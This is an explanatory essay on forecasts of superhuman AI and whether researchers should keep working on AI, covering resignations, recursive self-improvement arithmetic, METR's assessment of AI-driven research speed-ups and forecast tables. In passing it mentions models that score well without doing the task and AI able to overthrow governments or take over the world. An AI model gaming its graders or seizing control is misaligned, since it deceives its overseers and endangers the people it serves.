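# Short timelines to superhuman AI and the decision whether to keep working on AI

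## What decision does the prospect of superhuman AI force on people who work on AI?

Superhuman AI, sometimes called superintelligence, is artificial intelligence that does nearly all intellectual work better than the best human experts. Nobody has built it, but many people at AI companies expect it within a few years, and some regard it as close to inevitable. Anyone who holds those beliefs and works on AI has to decide whether to continue. The decision covers research projects, degrees and jobs at AI companies, and it also affects savings and family plans. It raises the older question of whether one person's contribution matters when others would do the same work anyway.

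People who work on AI have reached very different conclusions. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that builds training material for AI that could replace human workers, want automation to come faster, and in *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil say the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so. In a 2025 talk, *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, Anthropic researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein urged scientists to go "all in" on projects that change how AI turns out.

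Coxon and Sohl-Dickstein both expect superhuman AI soon. The Mechanize founders are more confident that it will come than that it will come soon. In 2025, according to the trade news site Outsource Accelerator, Barnett expected full automation to take 10 to 20 years, and Erdil and Besiroglu expected 20 to 30. Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's middle estimate had come down to 2040 by November 2026. Erdil and Besiroglu now work at Google DeepMind. Besiroglu moved there in August with more than ten Mechanize engineers, according to *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家.

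### The basic terms

A *timeline* is a person's probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a given milestone. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Patel that AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that if it isn't, this might happen in 2028 or 2029. A short timeline puts most of the probability within a few years. Sohl-Dickstein said that the consensus inside San Francisco's AI labs in 2025 was two to five years, and that people there called 10 to 30 years "long". Two timelines can be meaningfully compared only if they concern the same milestone. Erdil's 2040 date is for full automation. On the narrower question of whether a runaway burst of progress will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, Erdil gives a probability of about 20% and Kokotajlo gives one of over 50%.

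*Automated AI research* is AI doing the work of AI researchers with little human help. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) counts it as achieved when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) applies a similar test to programmers, defining an "Automated Coder" as AI that a company would lay off all its human software engineers to keep using for software engineering. Forecasters watch for these milestones because either might help set off an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next.

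*Capabilities work* is research and engineering that makes AI more powerful. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) describes a clear example, simulated workplaces where AI agents practise real tasks and learn by trial and reward. Coxon's research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text, was also capabilities work. *Safety work* is research, engineering and policy meant to keep powerful AI under control and beneficial. *Alignment*, Anthropic's description of its alignment team, gives the example of testing whether models stay honest and harmless in a wide range of circumstances.

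*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose two groups are chasing the same training method, and one publishes it in March where the other would have published in April. The first group may get all the citations, but its counterfactual impact is that the method came out one month earlier. Sohl-Dickstein includes a similar test, called "redundancy", in a checklist for choosing projects, and argues that a researcher who publishes first in a crowded race has still wasted the time, because the goal was to change the state of the world.

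### Three things that "working on AI" can mean

"Continuing to work on AI" can mean making it more capable, making it safer and better governed, or doing any research that takes years to produce results. Good advice about one can be bad advice about another, even for people with the same forecast.

Paul Christiano's position shows how a short timeline can be a reason to pause capabilities work but continue safety work. Christiano invented a standard method of training AI from human feedback while at OpenAI, now heads the Alignment Research Center, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance that, with no slowdown, AI able to overthrow the government will exist within a year, which is one of the shortest timelines. Christiano wants the labs to pause further progress on algorithms until they can protect their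 research secrets and their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, but he does not tell everyone to stop work or to race. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the rest of his advice, which is to put the effort into security and alignment. His proposal is for companies, and one engineer changing teams would not pause anything. But an engineer who found it convincing would have a reason to leave capabilities work for security or alignment.

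If superhuman AI is near, slow research may finish too late to be useful. Sohl-Dickstein quotes someone who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in three years, and who planned to finish a PhD in two, take a postdoctoral post and then apply for faculty jobs. Sohl-Dickstein's sources describe AGI as AI that equals or surpasses humans at all mental tasks. On that person's forecast, it would probably arrive before they got a faculty job. Sohl-Dickstein's rule is that a project should take less time than AI takes to improve substantially. Otherwise, the researcher does better to wait and do the project faster with a newer model. By this rule, a five-year project to make models safe is as hard to justify as one to make them more capable. The advice changes under Erdil's middle estimate of 2040, because a doctorate begun now and finished in 2031 would leave about nine years for its results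 to be useful.

Some work advances both safety and capabilities. Christiano thinks that better graders and ways to stop models from getting high scores without doing the task will help keep the next few generations of models behaving as intended. A model that no longer cheats is safer, but it is also a better product, and the company that sells it can spend the revenue on building a more capable one.

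### The argument that one person's work does not matter

Coxon's resignation statement, which Revkin (2026) reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, ends by asking researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Written out in full, the thought behind that phrase is a short argument:

1. Superhuman AI is near.
2. It will come whatever I do.
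3. My work matters only if it changes the outcome.
4. So my work does not matter.

People often hold steps 1 and 2 together, but they are separate claims. Coxon believes that superhuman systems will exist soon and that companies could still agree to slow down. The Mechanize founders believe that nobody can stop full automation and that it may take decades. Evidence that superhuman AI is near also doesn't show that nobody can delay it. Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows progress by much, so their forecast can't show that an attempt to slow it would fail.

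Step 4 needs only steps 2 and 3, but the near date in step 1 takes away an easy reply. A researcher who grants that superhuman AI will come regardless could still point to decades of useful results beforehand if it were forty years away, but would have little time for them if it were three. Testing step 1 means asking why some researchers expect superhuman AI within a few years, and how far anyone can trust such forecasts when making plans. Step 1 does not have to be certain to affect a decision. Kokotajlo and Erdil put its probability at over 50% and about 20% respectively, and agreed on Patel's podcast that society needs a workable plan at either figure. Researchers have to decide while step 1 is still uncertain whether to build a career for the near date or the far one, and which research is worth starting.

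Step 2 can mean that superhuman AI will come whatever any one person does, or that it will come whatever humanity does. Barnett and colleagues make the stronger, collective claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever it chooses now. The four-step argument needs only the weaker, individual version. Coxon could accept that his leaving would not change the schedule and still reject the collective version, because his hopes rest on agreements among American AI companies and perhaps a temporary ban on improving models. The debate over whether superhuman AI is inevitable is about the collective version, while the individual version depends on *replaceability*, the degree to which someone else would do a person's work about as well if that person did not.

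Even the individual version of step 2 leads to step 4 only if "the outcome" means just *whether* superhuman AI arrives. People also care when it arrives, who controls it and whether it does what they want, and all of that could vary even if its arrival is certain. Sohl-Dickstein relies on this distinction, granting in the talk that AGI is coming but calling it false that AI is beyond individual control. The talk includes examples of small early choices that had enormous consequences, such as a hobbyist's creation of Linux and the decision to put lead in petrol. These examples show that such choices exist, but they are weaker evidence about any particular researcher's odds, since nobody lists the early choices that came to nothing.

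Barnett and colleagues also distinguish whether a technology will arrive from when. They think that attempts to block a technology only delay it, and they end their essay by inviting software engineers to join them in speeding up full automation. These positions are consistent because, if full automation would bring cures that extend billions of lives, it is worth speeding up even if it is certain to happen.

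Step 3 is an ethical claim, so no forecast can settle it. Testing it means asking whether "what would happen without me" is the right question. A person might refuse to build something dangerous because taking part would be wrong, even if someone else would build it. Coxon's charge that the companies are "gambling with our lives" would be just as serious if his leaving changed nothing. Others see their work as part of a joint effort and don't think they need to show that the effort would have failed without them.

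Someone who accepts all four steps still has no reason to quit. If an engineer's work makes no difference to the outcome, neither does resigning, and the engineer can decide on the basis of pay, interest in the work and the company of colleagues. The argument therefore supports staying in a comfortable job at an AI company about as well as it supports giving up research to travel.

### How the rival conclusions arise

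The main responses to superhuman AI differ in which steps people accept and in what they think is still open.

| Conclusion | Is it near? | Will it come regardless? | What can still change | Is arrival good or bad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit and call for a slowdown (Coxon) | Yes | Not if companies and governments agree to slow down | Whether and how companies go ahead | Bad on the present course |
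| Join or stay, to build it responsibly (Anthropic staff, as Coxon describes them) | Yes | Yes, someone will build it | Who gets there first, and how carefully | Dangerous, and worse in careless hands |
| Hurry (Barnett and colleagues) | Perhaps not | Yes | The date | Good |
| Go all in on shifting the result (Sohl-Dickstein) | Yes | Yes | How it turns out | Could go either way |
| Live for the present | Yes | Yes | Nothing that one person can affect | Either |

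Only the person who lives for the present accepts all four steps of the argument. People who quit and people who stay can have surprisingly similar views. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon's statement was correct and that Anthropic has no plan yet. By Coxon's account, his former colleagues understand the stakes but believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. Although this account comes from someone who left, it is a believable explanation of the disagreement. Both sides fear the same thing, but they disagree about whether there is any better option than a race.

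### Whether arrival is good or bad

To decide whether to work on AI, people need a view on whether superhuman AI would be a good thing, which the numbered steps leave out. Knowing that their work has an effect isn't enough. Suppose everyone agrees that an engineer's work would bring superhuman AI forward by one week. Barnett and colleagues, who expect abundance and longer lives, would count that as a gain. Coxon would count it as a loss, because it leaves one week less to understand systems that might kill everyone.

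The reaction to Mechanize followed this pattern. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. When he announced the new company, Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, called him a "traitor", Fortune reported. Mowshowitz responded more calmly in *You Better Mechanize*. He disagreed with the founders' beliefs but found it quite understandable that people who held them would start such a company. The founders thought AGI was relatively far off, expected its problems to be remarkably easy, did not think acceleration would make those problems harder, and did not mind outcomes that Mowshowitz minds very much.

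The good-or-bad premise fixes the sign of any effect on the *date*. Effects on how well things go are different, because an optimist and a pessimist should both welcome a better chance that powerful AI does what people want. They will disagree about how much such work can achieve, since someone who expects AI to be safe by default sees little left to fix. A rough estimate of what a career does therefore has two parts:

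effect of a career ≈ (time by which it hastens arrival × value of that time) + (change in the chance of a good outcome × what is at stake)

The value of time in the first part is negative for anyone who wants a delay. A job can score well on one part and badly on the other. The Mechanize founders would see a drawback in safety tests that hold up a release, and Coxon might see one in a safety fix that makes a model easier to sell. Deciding whether to join, stay at or leave an AI company is hard largely because such a job affects both parts.

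A household planning its savings, education or children has to form a view on step 1 and on whether the arrival of superhuman AI will be good or bad. It can mostly ignore steps 2 and 3, because it will live with the result no matter who was responsible.

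## Why do some researchers expect superhuman AI within a few years?

The main argument for an early date does not assume that today's models are almost superhuman at everything. It starts with a single job, AI research, and has four steps:

1. AI takes over most of the work of AI researchers.
2. AI companies therefore find better ways to build and train models sooner.
3. The better models do more of the research and do it better, so the next improvement comes sooner still.
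4. Progress that would have taken many years takes one or two, and AI passes human experts in other fields as well.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that he now expects superintelligence by 2030, though early in the year he would have put it most of a decade away. Many readers disagreed. One of them, Jim, uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what Patel describes. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) largely agrees with Jim about the present. GPT-6, OpenAI's current generation of models, can solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar reward), but it can't do the job of Patel's video editor. Jim's experience is good evidence that AI can't yet do most jobs, but Patel's forecast only requires AI to be good at AI research. If it is, he expects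 one year to bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which came out about six years apart, and he expects the gains to spread to every kind of task.

### When the loop speeds up

Better AI makes research faster, but research also gets harder, because people find the easy improvements first. The loop speeds up only if the first effect is stronger than the second. Forecasters express the balance between them with a number, r. Let R be all the research effort that has ever gone into AI software, and let S be the efficiency of that software, meaning how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power. If each doubling of R yields r doublings of S, then

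S ∝ R^r

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency, S, lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so cumulative research effort, R, grows at a rate proportional to S. Each doubling of R takes twice as much work as the one before, but 2^r times as many AI researchers are doing it, so it takes 2/2^r times as long.

| r | Growth in software efficiency when total effort doubles | Time for the next doubling of effort, compared with the last |
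|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.74 times | 1.15 times as long |
| 1 | 2 times | the same |
| 1.2 | 2.30 times | 0.87 times as long |
| 2 | 4 times | half as long |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady exponential rate if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1. Even a value slightly above 1 has large effects over time. At r = 1.2, ten doublings of effort make the software about 4,000 times as efficient, and by then a doubling takes a quarter of the time it took at the start. Physical limits would end the process at some point, but that point can't be calculated from the formula.

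Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In *Do the returns to software R&D point towards a singularity?* (2024), written for Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and Anson Ho put r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and found the evidence from other kinds of software inconclusive. All these figures come from decades when people did the research, so they may be a poor guide to what happens when AI does it.

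Scarce computing power makes the condition harder to meet, because AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments. Suppose research effort grows with the square root of labour and the square root of computing power for experiments. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises effort by a factor of only 1.41, and the loop accelerates only if r is above 2. This threshold applies if r counts labour and computing power together. If r counts labour alone, with the number of chips held fixed, it already accounts for the limit on experiments and needs only to exceed 1. Two people can therefore quote the same value of r and disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

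### Use is not speed-up

Step 1 is the easiest to document, because AI companies track how much their staff use AI. Patel cites an OpenAI post about the tenth of its researchers who use AI most. At the start of summer 2026, they were using about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day, and by the end of August, over $7,000 worth. Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

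None of these figures shows that research is going faster. A researcher who spends seven times as much on agents may be paying for many failed attempts, and a company that can produce code more easily will write code it would once have skipped. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity.

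Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are not a reliable measure. METR (2026), a California nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. Anthropic put the productivity gain from a later model at about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, if this were true, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and swapping it for staff who could each do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful.

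### What METR found at Anthropic

The objection has much less force against evidence about results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how fast Anthropic's models are improving, which matters more than how much work its AI does. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data while preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied the company's records on test scores, training compute (the computing power used to build models), headcount and AI use.

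METR's main public measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence it saw, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

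METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the contributions simply add up, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. The finding surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

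Outsiders can't check the most important part of the case. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. The index scores are public, so anyone can argue about how much the pace has changed. But Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons for attributing most of the change to AI were among the cuts. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version.

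Anthropic and METR reached similar estimates of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, although both relied on the company's data. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but still thought a doubling plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators in that document.

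The result also depends on how the analysis is done. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across different ways of handling the benchmarks, and 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. METR suggested that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that another pattern also fits well, in which scores jump once when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrive and then climb 1.63 times as fast as before, which would be a smaller acceleration.

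### Did AI cause the speed-up?

The pace of AI progress can double for reasons unrelated to AI doing research, and it nearly did in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on Epoch's capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, when coding agents were still too weak to explain the change. The likely cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train to work through problems before answering, using reinforcement learning (practice on tasks, with rewards for success).

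Soon after the report came out, the blogger nostalgebraist used this history to challenge METR's explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts. The 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, at a different time. If reasoning training explains OpenAI's doubling, it might also explain Anthropic's, in which case agents helping researchers would not be the cause. Benjamin Todd had raised a similar possibility in May, suggesting in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might simply have been catching up after lagging behind on the index.

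METR agrees that other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but its 80% figure applies to what is keeping progress fast now. Anthropic cut the evidence for that distinction, so people who rely on public data can't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation. Future scores should help decide between the two explanations. A switch to better training would make Anthropic's line steeper once, as it did OpenAI's in 2024. If AI is speeding up research and the feedback loop is strengthening, the line should keep getting steeper.

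### How much faster are the researchers working?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. To estimate how much, Cotra first works out how much faster software progress must be. A model's overall capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on software improvements that make better use of that power. Suppose each contributed one unit of progress a year in the past. To double the total from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, software must contribute three, so software progress must triple. If software had instead contributed twice as much as computing power, it would have to speed up 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

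Scarce experiments matter in the second stage. Cotra assumes that finding improvements depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If computing power is held back, labour has to speed up by the square of the gain in software progress, so a two- to threefold gain requires a four- to ninefold speedup. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, the boost from AI has to keep growing to maintain the doubled pace. Cotra roughly estimates that the boost needed today is tenfold, as if each researcher did ten days' work in one.

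That is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. The match is weak support, because METR doubts answers to surveys of this kind and Cotra's answer depends heavily on the equal weighting. Tripling software progress, the top of the range, would require a fivefold gain in labour if labour counted for 70% of the research process, but a nearly fortyfold gain, which is hard to believe, if it counted for only 30%. So anyone who thinks that experiments are by far the tightest limit on research has reason to doubt that AI produced most of METR's doubling.

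The shortage of computing power therefore helps explain why an enormous gain in labour might produce only a modest gain in progress, but it doesn't show that progress must stall. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also cut METR's analysis of bottlenecks. The objection still stands, because outsiders can't tell how close the limit is.

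METR's result doesn't settle whether r is above 1 either. When a company first hands research tasks to AI, its effective workforce grows suddenly, and progress speeds up even if r is 0.5. r determines what happens afterwards, when almost no human work is left to hand over and further gains in labour have to come from better AI. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration gives superintelligence within a year. For the acceleration to last that long, it would have to continue after the initial gain from handing work over has ended.

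### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 a second company, OpenAI, published a record of its models' *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the results for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

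Better reasoning training can't explain this change, because the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, but delayed human work might. In gw's Shortform (2026), the LessWrong user gw points to a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI had spent the previous two years failing to scale up pretraining. The post suggests that once OpenAI solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human ideas at once and then use the chips it had waiting.

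This explanation can be roughly checked against the size of the drop. The new trend lowers the loss by 0.078 over six months, which would have taken about three and a half years at the old rate. Two years of saved-up progress at the old rate would account for just over half of the drop. But the old rate includes the years when pretraining was stuck, so it understates what OpenAI's researchers would normally have achieved, and gw's account also includes larger training runs. It remains a good rival explanation, though a backlog will be much harder to defend if the loss is still falling this fast in late 2027.

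A lower loss also doesn't translate directly into a more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. The reverse seems to be happening now. OpenAI's loss has broken sharply from its trend, while broader capability indexes have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a tentative explanation that METR researchers offered on 5 December: models differ in how much they gain from generating more text as they work, so better predictions may not raise test scores evenly.

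### The argument from mathematics

Patel was persuaded mainly by progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 they were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and in 2026 an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. On 20 November that year, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

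Patel argues that AI research suits these systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians place little value on a proof that teaches them nothing, whereas an AI company mostly wants training methods that work, even if nobody can explain why. Patel's example is the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, which Google researchers published in 2017. Other researchers had already identified its central idea, attention, as a way to pass information across long stretches of text. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas. An AI that has read widely and can keep trying indefinitely might be very good at finding such combinations, although the right one is much easier to see in hindsight.

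OpenAI's mass release of mathematical results in October 2026 shows how such a search might work. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 open problems in the release, out of about 4,000 that the model attempted. OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted. But each result used very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failures cost about the same, the whole search cost between $400,000 and $4 million. A company would accept a 94% failure rate in AI research at that cost, if it could recognise the successes.

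Counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim, seem to account for only a minority of AI's success in mathematics. A common objection is that they account for most of it, and Patel himself grants that AI's progress has leaned towards easily checked work of this kind. But Leech and colleagues classified only 78 of the 372 results (21%) as counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade, which suggests that AI relies on them slightly less than people do.

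A broader version of the objection is stronger. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. AI's solutions to famous problems don't answer Ord, because people had already posed those problems. Patel replies that AI companies have made enormous progress for 15 years without much new theory. This is a good reply if the next several years need only better versions of known methods. But if superhuman AI depends on an idea as new to the field as reinforcement learning once was, success on existing problems is much weaker evidence that it is near.

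### Can AI research be checked as easily as a proof?

A computer can check a formal proof with certainty and with little computation. AI research has no check quite as good, because a training method that helps a small model may not help a large one, and the only sure test is to train the large one. Cindy Wu raised a related objection with Patel, that before AI can improve a score, someone has to choose a score that measures the right thing and can't be gamed. Wu thinks this is most of the work of building general AI.

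Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as pretraining loss. Others could test how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, or how soon a model that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that improvements in learning methods tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers built the transformer to translate text, and it also proved good at generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and those models are now useful in many other fields.

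Wu also doubted that AI could simply automate the supply of training data. Patel's evidence on this comes from a study he paid for, in which the Princeton student Jerry Han compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering out poor text and generating artificial text, which ordinary machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other subjects. If AI can do what those researchers do, it can also improve the data.

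Patel is right that AI research has useful scores to aim at, but his best example, pretraining loss, covers only part of the process. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code, solve science problems and behave honestly. An AI that only lowered the loss could have missed the whole improvement from GPT-4o to o3. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that can be graded reliably, and grading is hardest for work that people themselves struggle to judge, such as choosing a research direction. Wu's objection therefore still applies to this later stage of training. METR's evidence doesn't answer it, because the doubling that METR measured is also on well-specified tasks.

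### The last human tasks

Even if AI does most research tasks almost instantly, the rest still take time. Suppose a share f of a researcher's work becomes instantaneous and everything else takes as long as before. A project that took one year now takes 1−f years, so the total speed-up is at most

1/(1−f)

If AI does half the work, research goes at most twice as fast. At 90% the limit is ten times as fast, and at 99% it is a hundred. These limits assume that AI's share takes no time, but in practice it takes some. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast as a person, research goes 5.3 times as fast.

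By this formula, Anthropic's researchers would work only 1.35 times as fast if the 26% of research that Claude "leads" took no time and everything else stayed the same. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speedup requires eliminating at least 90% of the old workload. Both figures can be right, because Claude also speeds up work that people lead. But the tenfold figure holds only if the work people still do by themselves used to take less than a tenth of their time. If choosing experiments and making sense of confusing results used to take a fifth of a researcher's week, and AI can't shorten that work, the speedup can't exceed five times.

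METR's report gives some reason to think the remaining human work is important. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extends the trend in Anthropic's data to near-full automation by the end of 2027. That extrapolation works only if the last tasks are about as easy to automate as the earlier ones, but companies usually automate the easiest tasks first.

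The tasks AI can't yet do limit how much it can speed up research, but this limit rises faster as automation approaches 100%. Going from 50% to 60% automation raises the maximum speedup from 2 times to 2.5, while going from 90% to 95% raises it from 10 times to 20. Research could therefore speed up only moderately for years and then very suddenly, when AI learns the last few tasks.

Companies can also work around a slow human step by using more computing power. If a researcher would need a week to choose the best of ten experiments, the company can run all ten instead. This saves the researcher a week but uses ten times as much computing power, so only a company with spare chips can do it.

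## How far can forecasts of the arrival date be trusted for planning?

Forecasts of superhuman AI are good enough to show that nobody can count on having decades before it arrives, but too unstable to justify planning around a particular year. Well-informed people disagree by more than ten years, and several moved their dates by a year or more during 2026. Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because they are predicting different events.

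Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in *Automating AI Research* (2026) the probability that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He said he reached his conclusion reluctantly. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in early 2026, includes a much later forecast by the philosopher Toby Ord, as well as the average forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions. The table compares these with forecasts from November 2026.

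| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, speaking to Patel | AI much better than humans at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers | Likely in 2027, if nobody slows down much |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
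| Jack Clark (Clark) | AI that could build its own successor unaided | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, speaking to Patel | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, speaking to Patel | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, speaking to Patel | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Dwarkesh Patel (Patel) | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
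| Metaculus users (Forethought) | Artificial general intelligence | About 5 years away |
| Toby Ord (Forethought) | AI that could take over the world and doubles the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038 |

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) announced in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The project's supplementary notes had implied the opposite, and its members had not all been making the same assumption. Anyone who expects governments or companies to slow AI down would therefore need to move the project's dates later.

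### Five milestones, five dates

The forecasts in the table, and others like them, concern at least five events:

- **Automated coding.** This is the Automated Coder milestone.
- **Automated research.** AI replaces human AI researchers.
- **All desk work.** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually every mental task. The AI Futures Project calls this Top-Expert-Dominating AI.
- **Wide effects.** AI changes civilisation, for example by making half of all people permanently unemployable.
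- **The point of no return.** Human decisions can no longer change how things turn out.

Some forecast dates differ only because they refer to different milestones, and "artificial general intelligence" is an especially poor label for a milestone. Ord notes that a February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that AI had already reached it.

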